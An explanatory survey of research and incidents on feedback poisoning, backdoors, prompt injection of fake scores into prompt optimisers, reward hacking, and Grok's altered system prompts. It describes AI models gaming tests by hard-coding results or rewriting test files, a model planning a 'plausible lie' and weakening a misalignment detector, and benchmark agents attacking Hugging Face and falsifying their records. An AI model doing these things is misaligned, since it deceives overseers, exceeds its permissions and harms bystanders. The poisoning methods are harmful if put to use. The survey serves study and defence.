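A company that trains on users' ratings is open to feedback poisoning, in which outsiders deliberately rate answers dishonestly. When ChatGPT became sycophantic, OpenAI had distorted its own reward signals by mistake, and the users whose ratings contributed sincerely liked the answers they rated.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested how much an attacker could do with an ordinary user account. The attacker can write prompts and rate the answers thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but can't write the answers or change the weights. Most earlier studies let the attacker choose the answers too. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, Entezami and Naseh (2025) note at least one exception, a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues in which ordinary users put trigger words in their prompts to corrupt the preference data a company collected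 from them.

Because the attacker cannot write the answer himself, he must get the model to write it. He gives the model a true statement and a false one and asks it to repeat one at random. He then gives a thumbs-up if the model repeats the false statement and a thumbs-down if it repeats the true one. If the company later trains on these ratings, the model may come to favour the false statement even when somebody else asks an ordinary question.

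GPT-5 produced the planted statement in 43% of samples, and the two small models in the study did so in 47% and 68%. The researchers prompted GPT-5 but did not train it, so they tested only the first step of the attack on a commercial model.

### Why an even chance works best

Hillel and colleagues mainly trained with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), a method that learns from single answers marked good or bad, which suits thumbs ratings. KTO adjusts the weights to reduce this loss:

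L = E[1 − σ(f β (r − z))], where r = log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The model in training gives the answer a probability of π(y|x), and a frozen reference copy from before training gives it π_ref(y|x), so r is positive if training has made the answer more likely. The KL divergence between the two models, z, measures how far the answers to that prompt have shifted overall. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, β sets how sharply the loss responds (0.1 in these experiments), and E is the average over all the rated answers. After a thumbs-up, the loss falls as r rises, so training makes that answer more likely. A thumbs-down makes the answer less likely.

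Suppose the model repeats the false statement with probability p and the true one with probability 1 − p. A thumbs-up raises the model's internal score for the false statement by an amount proportional to 1 − p, because an answer that is already almost certain can't become much more likely. But the attacker can cast that vote only when the model repeats the false statement, so the average increase per attempt is proportional to p(1 − p). This product is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%, so an even chance is roughly 25 times as useful to the attacker. Giving true statements a thumbs-down doubles the average increase at every value of p, so the comparison is unchanged.

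Hillel and colleagues also give r starting near zero on such prompts as a reason. But the trained model and its reference copy are identical at the start, so r starts at zero on every prompt, and this can't explain why the even ones differ.

### A choice between two answers

Most experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and the researchers checked the results on Qwen2.5-7B. The training set usually had 2,000 rated answers, of which 200 were poisoned. The rest came from a public preference dataset that stood in for honest users' ratings.

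There were three kinds of poison: made-up facts about fictional animals, such as the "wag"; false financial news, such as a report that the S&P 500 had dropped 9%; and Python code that switches off the check on a website's security certificate. Without that check, someone could intercept the connection and read or change the data.

| Poisoned content | Chosen from two options | Produced in an open answer |
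|---|---|---|
| Fictional animals | 5% before, 51% or 65% after | No effect at ordinary volumes |
| False financial news | 34% before, 80.7% after | No effect at ordinary volumes |
| Insecure code | 53% after | 60% after |
| Fictional animals, trained with DPO instead of KTO | 11% | 5% |

Each multiple-choice question offered a poisoned answer and a healthy one, so a model choosing at random would pick the poisoned one half the time. After the attack, the model picked the false answer about wags 51% of the time, so it no longer favored the true answer but barely favored the false one. The rate rose to 65% when the attacker ended each prompt with the question whose answer he wanted to corrupt, which tied the rating to that question. The model picked the insecure code 53% of the time, which is also close to even. Only the financial news attack produced a strong preference for the poisoned answer,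 and the model was already unreliable on that topic before the attack.

The researchers also tried placing the false answers directly in the training data, each paired with an ordinary question. The model then chose the falsehood 97% of the time and repeated it in 93% of open answers. So preference training can teach a model new "facts" quite thoroughly, and the attack is weaker because the attacker has limited access.

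The poisoned models scored about as well as before on TinyMMLU, a short test of general ability covering many school and university subjects. A company that relied on such a test to catch regressions would not have noticed the poisoning.

### Open questions gave weaker results

People don't usually give a chatbot two answers to choose from. When the researchers asked open questions instead, the model wrote the insecure code in 60% of its solutions but did not repeat the false facts or news. They tried training sets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples with up to 40% poisoned, or as many as 2,000 dishonest ratings, and the model still answered as it had before. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave a poisoned answer 16% of the time.

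Hillel and colleagues suggest that the code was easier because the model could already write both versions, so the ratings only had to shift it from one to the other. To talk about wags as real animals, it had to override what it would otherwise have said.

These figures support only part of the paper's main claim, that "a single unprivileged user can induce persistent, system-wide changes to model behavior". One determined person could submit two hundred ratings, and the code result is alarming because a programmer could easily miss one changed setting. But on this evidence, someone who wants a chatbot to spread a false story would need thousands of ratings and half of the training data, and would still fail five times out of six.

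The changes are "persistent" in the sense that they outlast the attacker's conversation. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, use a stricter definition of persistence that includes surviving further training on clean data. The main experiments in *LLM Hypnosis* tested models after a single poisoned round, whereas a company would keep training its model.

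The training data may also be cleaner than the data from a real attack. A script assembled the poisoned examples from prepared statements and attached the ratings, but in live conversation Zephyr sometimes added its own text around the planted statement.

Hillel and colleagues repeated the fictional-animals experiment with DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt. Its loss is L = −E[log σ(β(r_w − r_l))], where r_w and r_l are the values of r for the answers the user preferred and rejected. They call the effects comparable to those of KTO. It is unclear from their wording whether 11% is the final rate or the increase, but either is far below 51% or 65%. The DPO result shows that the attack works with more than one training method, though the choice of method may still affect how well it works.

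A second set of DPO results helps to explain why a model may favour a poisoned answer and yet rarely give it. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) poisoned 10% of a preference dataset so that the preferred answers about AI were hostile to it. Their attacker supplies the dataset and can write the answers, so he is much more powerful than a user who can only rate them. Even so, hostile answers to new prompts about AI rose only from 1% to 30% in Pythia-2.8B and from 1% to 7% in Qwen2.5-7B. On the poisoned training pairs, Pythia gave the hostile answer a higher probability than the alternative 98.7% of the time, and Qwen did so 99.6% of the time.

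Wu and colleagues suggest this may be because DPO rewards the gap in probability between two answers, not the probability of the preferred one. For example, suppose a model gives a false answer with a probability of 0.1% and the true answer in the pair with 1%, with the rest spread over other wordings. If training changes these to 0.5% and 0.05%, the false answer becomes ten times as likely as the true one. The model would pick it about 91% of the time if it had to choose between the two, but would write it only once in 200 answers. Multiple-choice scores can therefore overstate the danger.

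### Whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters

Collecting more honest ratings protects a model only if an attacker then needs more dishonest ones to corrupt it. An attacker who needs 1% of the data must submit 100,000 ratings to corrupt a set of 10 million, but if 200 ratings are enough for a set of any size, adding honest ones gives no protection.

Hillel and colleagues found evidence that poisoning can work even when clean examples far outnumber poisoned ones. They mixed 100 poisoned examples of financial news with 10,000 clean ones, and the model chose the false headline in 73% of two-option questions, compared with 34% without the poisoned examples. They suggest that the poisoned examples all shift the model in the same direction, while honest ratings on other subjects do little to counter that shift.

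The largest experiments on this question, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), support the same conclusion. They pre-trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and hid a backdoor in them, meaning a bad behaviour (here, writing gibberish) that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. A hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

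Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning, where the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. But they let the attacker write whole training examples, and they did not study ratings.

Rando and Tramèr (2023) earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion for preference data in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. They studied the older and longer procedure, in which the developer trains a reward model to imitate people's preferences, then trains the chatbot on the reward model's scores. Their attacker is a hired rater who adds a secret word to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful answer as better.

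The reward model was easy to corrupt. With 0.5% of the data poisoned (212 examples), its accuracy at recognising the safer answer fell from about 75% to 44% when the secret word was present. The chatbot was much harder to corrupt, and the backdoor appeared only when around 5% of the data was poisoned (about 2,100 examples). At 3%, the attack worked if the chatbot was trained on the data twice, but less well than at 5% with a single pass. Rando and Tramèr took this as a sign that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned prompts used in training. The evidence is weak, because repeating the same examples is not equivalent to adding new ones. In their other runs, the size of the dataset was fixed, so the number and the share rose together.

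Theory also suggests that the share of corrupted data matters more than the number of corrupted examples. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) cites a proof by Nika and colleagues that the number of false preference pairs an attacker must add grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. Yang, Xu and Lai calculate a minimum for an attacker who instead reverses existing labels. In a simplified kind of model trained with DPO, each reversed label can shift the pull of the training data by at most 2β, so the attacker needs at least ‖g‖/(2β) reversals, where ‖g‖ is the strength with which the honest data pull the model away from the behaviour he wants. With β at 0.1, a pull of 20 requires at least 100 reversals. If the company collects twice as many honest examples of the same kind, the pull roughly doubles to about 40 and the minimum rises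 to about 200.

Honest examples on unrelated subjects, however, would add little to that pull. The two sides may therefore be reconcilable, if the attacker has to outweigh only the honest examples that contradict him. The fine-tuning experiment by Souly and colleagues fits this reading. They increased the number of harmless everyday instructions a hundredfold, but always included as many refusals to harmful requests, which opposed the poison most directly, as poisoned examples. In Rando and Tramèr's preference data, by contrast, all the honest examples taught the model to be harmless, which is what the attacker was trying to undo.

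If that is right, popular subjects with many honest ratings are fairly safe, while obscure companies and little-used software libraries are vulnerable. Settling the question would require an experiment that keeps the poisoned examples fixed and varies only the honest examples that contradict them. Neither measure is enough to predict the damage. Wu and colleagues trained two models with DPO on data that was 10% poisoned, and one gave hostile answers about four times as often as the other.

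### False scores can also corrupt a prompt

Dishonest feedback can do harm even when nobody retrains the model. Some businesses use a prompt optimiser, a language model that improves another model's system prompt. It reads a batch of users' queries with the answers and their scores, writes a new system prompt intended to score better, and repeats the process. Any false scores enter the optimiser's context instead of changing the model's weights.

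Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised*, tested this with GPT-4.1 as both the optimiser and the model that answered. They started from a plain one-line system prompt and ran 50 rounds of 10 harmful requests each. They measured the attack success rate as the share of 300 other harmful requests that the model fulfilled. The rise is the highest rate in any round minus the starting rate, and it can be off by 0.01 because the figures are rounded.

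| What the attacker does | Starting rate | Highest rate | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends harmful queries only | 0.07 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| Adds fake scores to all the queries | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Adds fake scores to 10% of the data | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Adds fake scores, but the optimiser has a defence | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Takes over the real score and rewards harm | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

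Harmful queries alone did not help the attacker, because after the first batch the optimiser rewrote the system prompt to put safety first. To control the real score, an attacker would have to break into the scoring service or bribe its staff, but anyone can add a fake score by aiming a prompt injection at the optimiser. The attacker ends a query with a line that looks like positive feedback on a harmful answer, and the optimiser mistakes it for real feedback.

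The highlighting defence marks where the user's text begins and ends, so that the optimiser can distinguish a score inside the query from real feedback. This cut the rise from 0.23 to 0.07 without making the answers less helpful. However, the researchers tested it against their own fake scores, and an adaptive attacker might find wording that works despite the marks.

The operator's choice of score mattered as much as the attack. All the rows above except the last used a helpfulness score, which apparently also penalised harmful answers. When Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues used a correctness score instead, harmful queries alone raised the success rate by 0.18, and fake scores raised it by 0.48. An operator could mistakenly choose such a score even without an attacker.

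The newer GPT-5.1 was also vulnerable, starting at 0.01 and rising by 0.24 when the attacker controlled the score. These numbers lean pessimistic because they record the worst of 50 rounds in a single run of each experiment. The damage would also be easy to spot, since the worst system prompt in the study told the model to ignore its safety protocols.

### Defences against dishonest ratings

The most obvious defence is to limit how many ratings from one account can enter training. If a company counted at most 10 per account in each round, an attacker would need 20 accounts to plant the 200 ratings that produced the insecure code, and 500 accounts to plant the 5,000 that got a false fact into 16% of answers. A cap makes most sense if the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, because honest ratings then offer little protection. These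 account totals are only arithmetic. The experiments treated ratings as anonymous data, so they do not show how well a cap would work against someone who can create accounts easily.

Filtering out poisoned prompts is hard. Rando and Tramèr point out that a company can't just discard harmful prompts, because it collects them on purpose to teach the model to refuse. The attack in *LLM Hypnosis* is easier to spot, since its prompts ask the model to choose at random between prepared statements, and a filter could look for that pattern. However, the attack worked just as well when the researchers varied the wording, so a filter that matched fixed phrases would probably miss some of the prompts.

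The filters developers use to stop test answers from leaking into training may not protect against poisoning at all. In their main experiments, which used supervised fine-tuning, Wu and colleagues put poison in a benchmark's test questions, had a language model paraphrase them, and then used this kind of filter to delete any training example that resembled the originals too closely. The backdoor still worked at least 90% of the time.

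Rando and Tramèr suggest having one person write the prompt and another rate the answers. This would weaken the *LLM Hypnosis* attack, which relies on the attacker rating the answers to his own prompts. A stranger who saw a false claim about a wag might well give it a thumbs-down. But they make the suggestion in a footnote, with no experiment to support it, and a company would need permission to show users' conversations to other people.

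Researchers are also working on training methods that tolerate some dishonest labels. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes versions of DPO for when an attacker can reverse a limited number of preferences. Someone who rates responses to his own prompts has more freedom, since he also chooses the subject and the two statements.

The surest protection is to keep users' ratings out of training and use them only to find problems for staff to investigate. Ratings then can't directly change the model's weights. However, the company loses a training signal it had good reasons to want, as OpenAI did when it added thumbs ratings to ChatGPT's training. A less drastic option is to hold back each new batch of ratings, train a test copy of the model on it, and ask that copy open questions about any subject with an unusual cluster of ratings. A general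 exam would probably not be enough, since the TinyMMLU scores did not change.

If poisoned data does reach the model, later training may weaken its effect. Souly and colleagues trained poisoned models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps and found that one type of backdoor slowly weakened. The speed varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data, and they could not explain why.

None of these studies documents a feedback-poisoning attack on a commercial model. Souly and colleagues did plant backdoors in GPT-3.5-turbo, but they did it by submitting poisoned examples to OpenAI's fine-tuning service as customers. Hillel and colleagues trained only open models. They acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they can't evaluate, and say they contacted the major providers about the weakness. A successful attack might be hard to recognise. A model that recommends an insecure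 setting could have learned it from dishonest ratings or from the many careless examples on the web, and only the company could check its rating logs to tell which.

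## Models that learn to game their scoring

Dishonest ratings come from people, but in reward hacking the model itself finds a way to score well without doing the task.

Developers often score code by running tests on it, which gives a model many chances to game the score. Suppose a model in training has to fix a buggy function that should cut any price by 10%. It earns a reward of 1 if the function passes two tests, one checking that 100 becomes 90 and the other that 50 becomes 45. The model could repair the calculation, or it could leave the bug alone and add two lines that return 90 when the price is 100 and 45 when it is 50. This special-casing earns the same reward, but the function still gives the wrong answer for a price of 80.

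### How training strengthens a trick

Suppose the model attempts an honest repair 98% of the time and special-cases the tests the other 2%. The bug is hard, so honest repairs pass only 30% of the time, while special-casing always passes. In 1,000 attempts, 294 honest repairs and 20 special-cased answers pass. If the developer trains the model until its answers match the mix of passing attempts, the share of special-cased answers rises from 2% to 6.4% (20 / 314). Repeating the process gives the figures in the middle column below. The last column gives the figures for an easier bug, which honest repairs fix 90% of the time.

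| Rounds of training | Trick's share, hard bug | Trick's share, easy bug |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 6.4% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 43% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 89% | 3.3% |

Each round multiplies the ratio of tricks to honest repairs by 1/q, where q is the honest pass rate, so a trick spreads fastest on tasks the model usually fails. Real reinforcement learning changes the weights in smaller steps, and the model gets better at honest repairs, which slows the trick's spread. But a trick can't spread if the model never tries it, so the outcome depends heavily on how the model comes to make its first few attempts at cheating.

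### What else Anthropic's model learned

The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a study Anthropic published in November 2025. The researchers gave a pre-trained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined bad actors and pretend to follow safety rules, though nobody had trained or told it to.

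Some of the evidence comes from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. In one sample, when asked about its goals, the model reasons that its real aim is to hack Anthropic's servers and that admitting this would get it shut down, so it prepares a "plausible lie" about wanting to help people. The researchers also asked the model to help write code for the study, and it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. The tool is stronger evidence than the talk of hacking servers, because in writing it the model acted on its reasoning.

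Anthropic tried to correct the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains on people's preferences between answers. Afterwards, the model behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned in programming tasks, so ordinary chat tests could easily have missed the problem.

Anthropic got better results by changing the system prompt during training to say that reward hacking was allowed, a method called inoculation prompting. The model kept cheating in training but misbehaved far less elsewhere. Prompts that strictly forbade cheating made the misalignment much worse.

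Anthropic theorizes that a model with permission to cheat stops associating cheating with deception and sabotage. This would also explain why the warnings backfired. If the prompt forbids cheating but the tests reward it, training teaches the model that breaking rules is rewarded, and the model can apply that lesson in other situations. If the prompt permits cheating, the model can give the same answers without breaking a rule. Anthropic says it already uses this technique, but it doesn't fix the flaws in the tests.

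### Cheats that slip into the training data

The hints made Anthropic's study somewhat artificial. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) showed in *Countdown-Code* that the first cheats can also appear by accident. Their task is an arithmetic puzzle in which a model must combine numbers such as 3, 7 and 25, using each once, to reach a target such as 68 (25 × 3 − 7). The model can edit two files, one containing the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and the other containing the test. It earns the training reward if the test passes, but the researchers also check its answer against the original puzzle. They count an answer as reward hacking if it passes the test but fails their check.

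Before reinforcement learning, developers often fine-tune a model on answers from a stronger one. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 190 of these (1.2%) were cheats, which the filter kept because they also passed the test. The researchers noticed that o4-mini sometimes cheated when it could not find a solution.

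Without fine-tuning, only two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. The researchers then fine-tuned the models that had not learned to cheat. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated in over 96% of their answers, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B in less than 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B in hardly any. All of these models had almost never cheated just after fine-tuning, so a developer testing them then would have seen almost nothing wrong.

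The examples also seem to teach a particular way to cheat. Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the test so that it accepted anything. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat without any examples, changed the target to a number it could reach. The difference between the models could explain this, but *Right in the Right Way* (2026) makes that less likely. In that study, Qwen2.5-3B also began editing the test file under ordinary reinforcement learning, after it was fine-tuned on examples of which 10% were cheats.

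Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of cheats in a set of 2,000 examples, using 5%, 10% and 20%. Cheating started earlier when the share was higher. They contrast this with the finding by Souly and colleagues that a fixed number of poisoned examples works at any scale. But the number of cheats also rose, from 100 to 400, so this experiment can't separate the effect of the share from that of the number.

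A comparison between their experiments better supports the idea that bad examples have to outweigh the honest ones that contradict them. Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20% after seeing about 190 cheats among 15,599 examples, but reached about 80% when 100 of 2,000 examples were cheats. In both cases, every honest example solved the same kind of puzzle as the cheats. Fewer cheats did more harm because they made up a larger share of the examples, although the amount of training also differed.

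### How the cheating spread, and what limited it

The cheating carried over to other programming tasks. Khalifa and colleagues tested the models on HumanEval, a standard set of coding problems, showing them up to three tests for each problem and hiding the rest. Another language model judged whether the solutions that passed the visible tests had cheated, for example by copying the expected values into the code. The rate of cheating rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Qwen2.5-7B had overwritten the test on the puzzles, but here the models special-cased it, so they had apparently learned something more general than one trick. The percentages are rough because the judge's agreement with human reviewers was only moderate to substantial.

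The researchers tried several repairs on Qwen2.5-7B, and all of them brought cheating on the puzzles below 20%. Some also made the model solve fewer puzzles honestly. A strict instruction not to modify the tests reduced the share of correct answers to zero, and a milder one left it near 40%. Inoculation prompting nearly eliminated cheating once the researchers removed the permission to cheat, but correct answers fell early in training and only partly recovered.

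Deleting the cheating examples before fine-tuning worked best. Cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles. Deleting them requires a reliable way to check every example, but only once. If that is impossible, a developer can reduce the reward for answers that tamper with the files. Software can detect the tampering by comparing the files before and after. The penalty also lowered the cheating rate on HumanEval from 38% to 15%.

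Models can find loopholes without hints or bad examples, as IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes. Pin-Yu Chen's team built four training games with deliberate loopholes, in which a model could:

- follow safety rules only when the writing style suggested a test;
- report on the correctness of its own answers, with occasional audits;
- write poor summaries that shared many words with a reference text;
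- change the field that recorded its score.

In the first two games, the models found the exploit by chance, were rewarded for it and used it more often. When audits were infrequent, they learned to claim success whether or not they had succeeded. To take an invented example, if a false claim earns 1 point when unchecked and loses 5 when checked, lying gains points on average as long as audits cover fewer than one claim in six.

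Chen's team found that exploits could transfer to new tasks, and that a model fine-tuned on a cheating model's answers cheated more. Cheating often increased as real skill improved, so better scores could hide it. Because the researchers planted the loopholes, their results do not show how common such loopholes are in commercial training.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a search for better scores on a benchmark led to a real attack. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which measures how well models can exploit security flaws. Starting on July 8, it launched tens of thousands of agents, some running GPT-5.6 Sol and others unreleased models. OpenAI intended to keep the agents isolated from one another.

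*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of these agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Those agents ran their own code on its servers and moved further into its systems. OpenAI reported that the agents reached ExploitGym's solutions in Hugging Face's live database.

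OpenAI accidentally gave many of the agents impossible tasks. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret answer to any task, but they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in an unintended way. The investigators concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand the scorer. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Cotra compared the agents to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage so they can swap it.

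The agents also falsified the record of what they had done in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, always on a small scale. In the reasoning the investigators read, the agents wanted to fool the scorer, not people. Agents also joined the attack after recognising that it was unethical and outside their task.

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had only six days at OpenAI, whose own investigation was still going on, and they accepted no payment. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note.

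Their report covers the agents' behaviour during the test but does not establish how training produced it. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, examined one possible cause. They trained a large Anthropic model on 80 production environments they knew were hackable, and called the result Hacker-Opus. In a simulation of the Hugging Face incident, Hacker-Opus stole credentials, searched for the answer key and tried to take over the grader. The model they started from never carried out an unauthorised attack.

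Hacker-Opus was less broadly misaligned than the model in Anthropic's 2025 study. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that Hacker-Opus sabotaged research or tried to preserve itself, and it seemed aligned in tests with no clear grader and no reward for misbehaving. They tentatively call reward hacking a plausible risk factor for the recent attacks. Their before-and-after comparison is good evidence about their own model, but it cannot show what OpenAI's training had taught the agents in July.

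### How often released models cheat

A cheating rate depends heavily on the test. Hacker-Opus shows that a model can either behave well or attack depending on whether the scorer is visible, and METR (2026) believes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task also affect the rate. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated on the same harness. For example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer to one task.

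METR's results show how much cheating can distort a measurement. METR estimated a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted as success. METR did not consider either figure reliable.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports attempted cheating in every model the institute checked. The rate did not clearly rise or fall with capability, which suggests that training methods matter more. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor can miss cases. When AISI asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time.

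The table adds figures from three sources:

- The AISI rate comes from The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.
- The results on impossible tasks come from *Reward Hacking*, a digest of the system card in which Anthropic reports its tests of Claude Mythos Preview.
- The newest figures come from Gray Swan, an AI security company, and appear in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Gray Swan published them on December 1, according to Albeu's *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë*.

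| Test | Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| AISI cybersecurity tasks | GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| Impossible coding tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0%, or 37.5% with a warning not to cheat |
| Impossible coding tasks | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5%, or 20.0% with a warning |
| Impossible computer-use tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0%, or 31.6% with a warning |
| Impossible computer-use tasks | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3%, or 3.8% with a warning |
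| Gray Swan's 25 scenarios | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Gray Swan's 25 scenarios | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gray Swan's 25 scenarios | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gray Swan's 25 scenarios | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Only rates from the same test are comparable. On an impossible task, cheating is the only way to pass, so those rates are weak evidence of how often a model cheats on tasks it can solve honestly. The warnings usually reduced cheating, but Opus 4.6 cheated more on computer-use tasks when warned. Recent models differed enormously on the same Gray Swan scenarios, though GPT-6.2 Astra's low cheating rate there may not hold elsewhere.

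### Cheating on a test and harming a customer

Most of the cheating in these evaluations only distorted the measurement, making a model look more capable than it was. Hugging Face suffered a real intrusion, but as a bystander, not as a customer using the agents.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack and the commercial products have extra safeguards. That seems reasonable, but Anthropic also says that its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment this severe, and that reward hacking gets harder to reduce as models advance.

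Ordinary customers are more likely to encounter a case like the discount function. A finished model earns no reward when a customer uses it, but it keeps the habits it learned in training. When a programmer asks an agent to make failing tests pass, the tests act as a scorer the agent can see. If the agent hard-codes results for the two tested prices, the tests pass, but the shop charges the wrong amount for everything else.

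None of these rates measures how often that happens to customers. The HumanEval results come closest, but they involve small open models that the researchers had trained on a task with an obvious loophole. Customers can still take the same precautions as the researchers by keeping some tests hidden from the agent and checking whether it has edited the others.

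## Grok's altered instructions in 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, misbehaved three times in 2025 after its instructions changed. According to xAI, no retraining was involved. Grok replies publicly when people tag it in posts on the social network X, so its failures were easy to see.

### The edits of February and May

In February, X users found a new instruction in Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin, who said an employee had made the change without asking anyone to confirm it, believing it would help. xAI removed the line after people complained. Babuschkin said Musk was not involved and that the system was "working as it should", since users could read the prompt. Being able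 to read the prompt did help people find the fault quickly, but one employee had still been able to change it without approval.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone changed the system prompt of the Grok reply bot on X. In unrelated conversations, the bot began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory about the killing of white farmers. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists examples in which users had asked about HBO's name changes, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match. When users objected, Grok apologised and then went back to South Africa, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

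Users and a New York Times reporter, Aric Toler, drew attention to the replies before xAI commented. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, the replies stopped within a few hours and many were deleted. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, then called the edit unauthorised and said that whoever made it had circumvented the review process for prompt changes. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* notes that xAI did not explain how this was possible or why nobody noticed at first.

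The exact wording of the edit is uncertain. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports an instruction that applied "even if the query is unrelated", which would explain the baseball answer. The Decoder shows a version that Grok produced, and chatbots can invent parts of their own prompts. That version reportedly also asked for scepticism towards mainstream narratives. On May 15 Grok questioned whether the Nazis had killed six million Jews, so the instruction about South Africa may also have affected its answers about the Holocaust.

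### Old instructions come back in July

On July 4, Musk announced that Grok had improved significantly. A few days later, it was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". It repeated a trope common among neo-Nazis more than 100 times in an hour, according to *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025).

xAI apologised and published an explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated some code in the software around the bot. The update unexpectedly added a set of deprecated instructions, meaning old ones that xAI no longer intended to use. It stayed live for 16 hours. The full statement, copied on the Dutch web page *groks instructies*, says that xAI switched the bot off at 3:13 p.m. on July 8 and that the fault was independent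 of the underlying language model.

To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, which means removing parts of the prompt to see whether the behaviour changes. It blamed three instructions:

- to tell it like it is, without fear of offending politically correct people;
- to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in the reply;
- to reply "just like a human" and keep the conversation engaging.

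Replying in the same tone as a post is harmless when someone tags the bot in a joke about football, but antisemitic when the post is a rant about Jews. The other two instructions made a refusal less likely, because refusing is rarely engaging and might look like political correctness. xAI says the bot also reinforced hate speech already in a thread. Grok's own replies become part of the thread, so one bad reply could presumably influence the next.

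The echoing explanation is plausible but incomplete. Engadget reports that some replies contained Nazi references without any prompting, and xAI's statement gives no figures from its ablations. Willison (2026) reports that the programmer Ian Bicking doubts a small prompt change could push other companies' models into Nazism. Even if removing the three instructions stopped the behaviour, Grok's training may have left it unusually susceptible to them.

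xAI removed the instructions, but the posts they had produced remained. That same week, xAI released a new model, Grok 4. When people asked for its surname, it searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI patched the system prompt again, telling Grok not to trust outside sources about its identity.

### Unauthorised edits and authorised mistakes

| Month in 2025 | What changed | xAI's account of approval | Time live |
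|---|---|---|---|
| February | A new line shielded Musk and Trump from criticism | An employee did not ask for it | Not stated |
| May | A new instruction concerned a political topic | Someone circumvented review | A few hours |
| July | A code update restored old instructions | No claim that anyone acted without permission | 16 hours |

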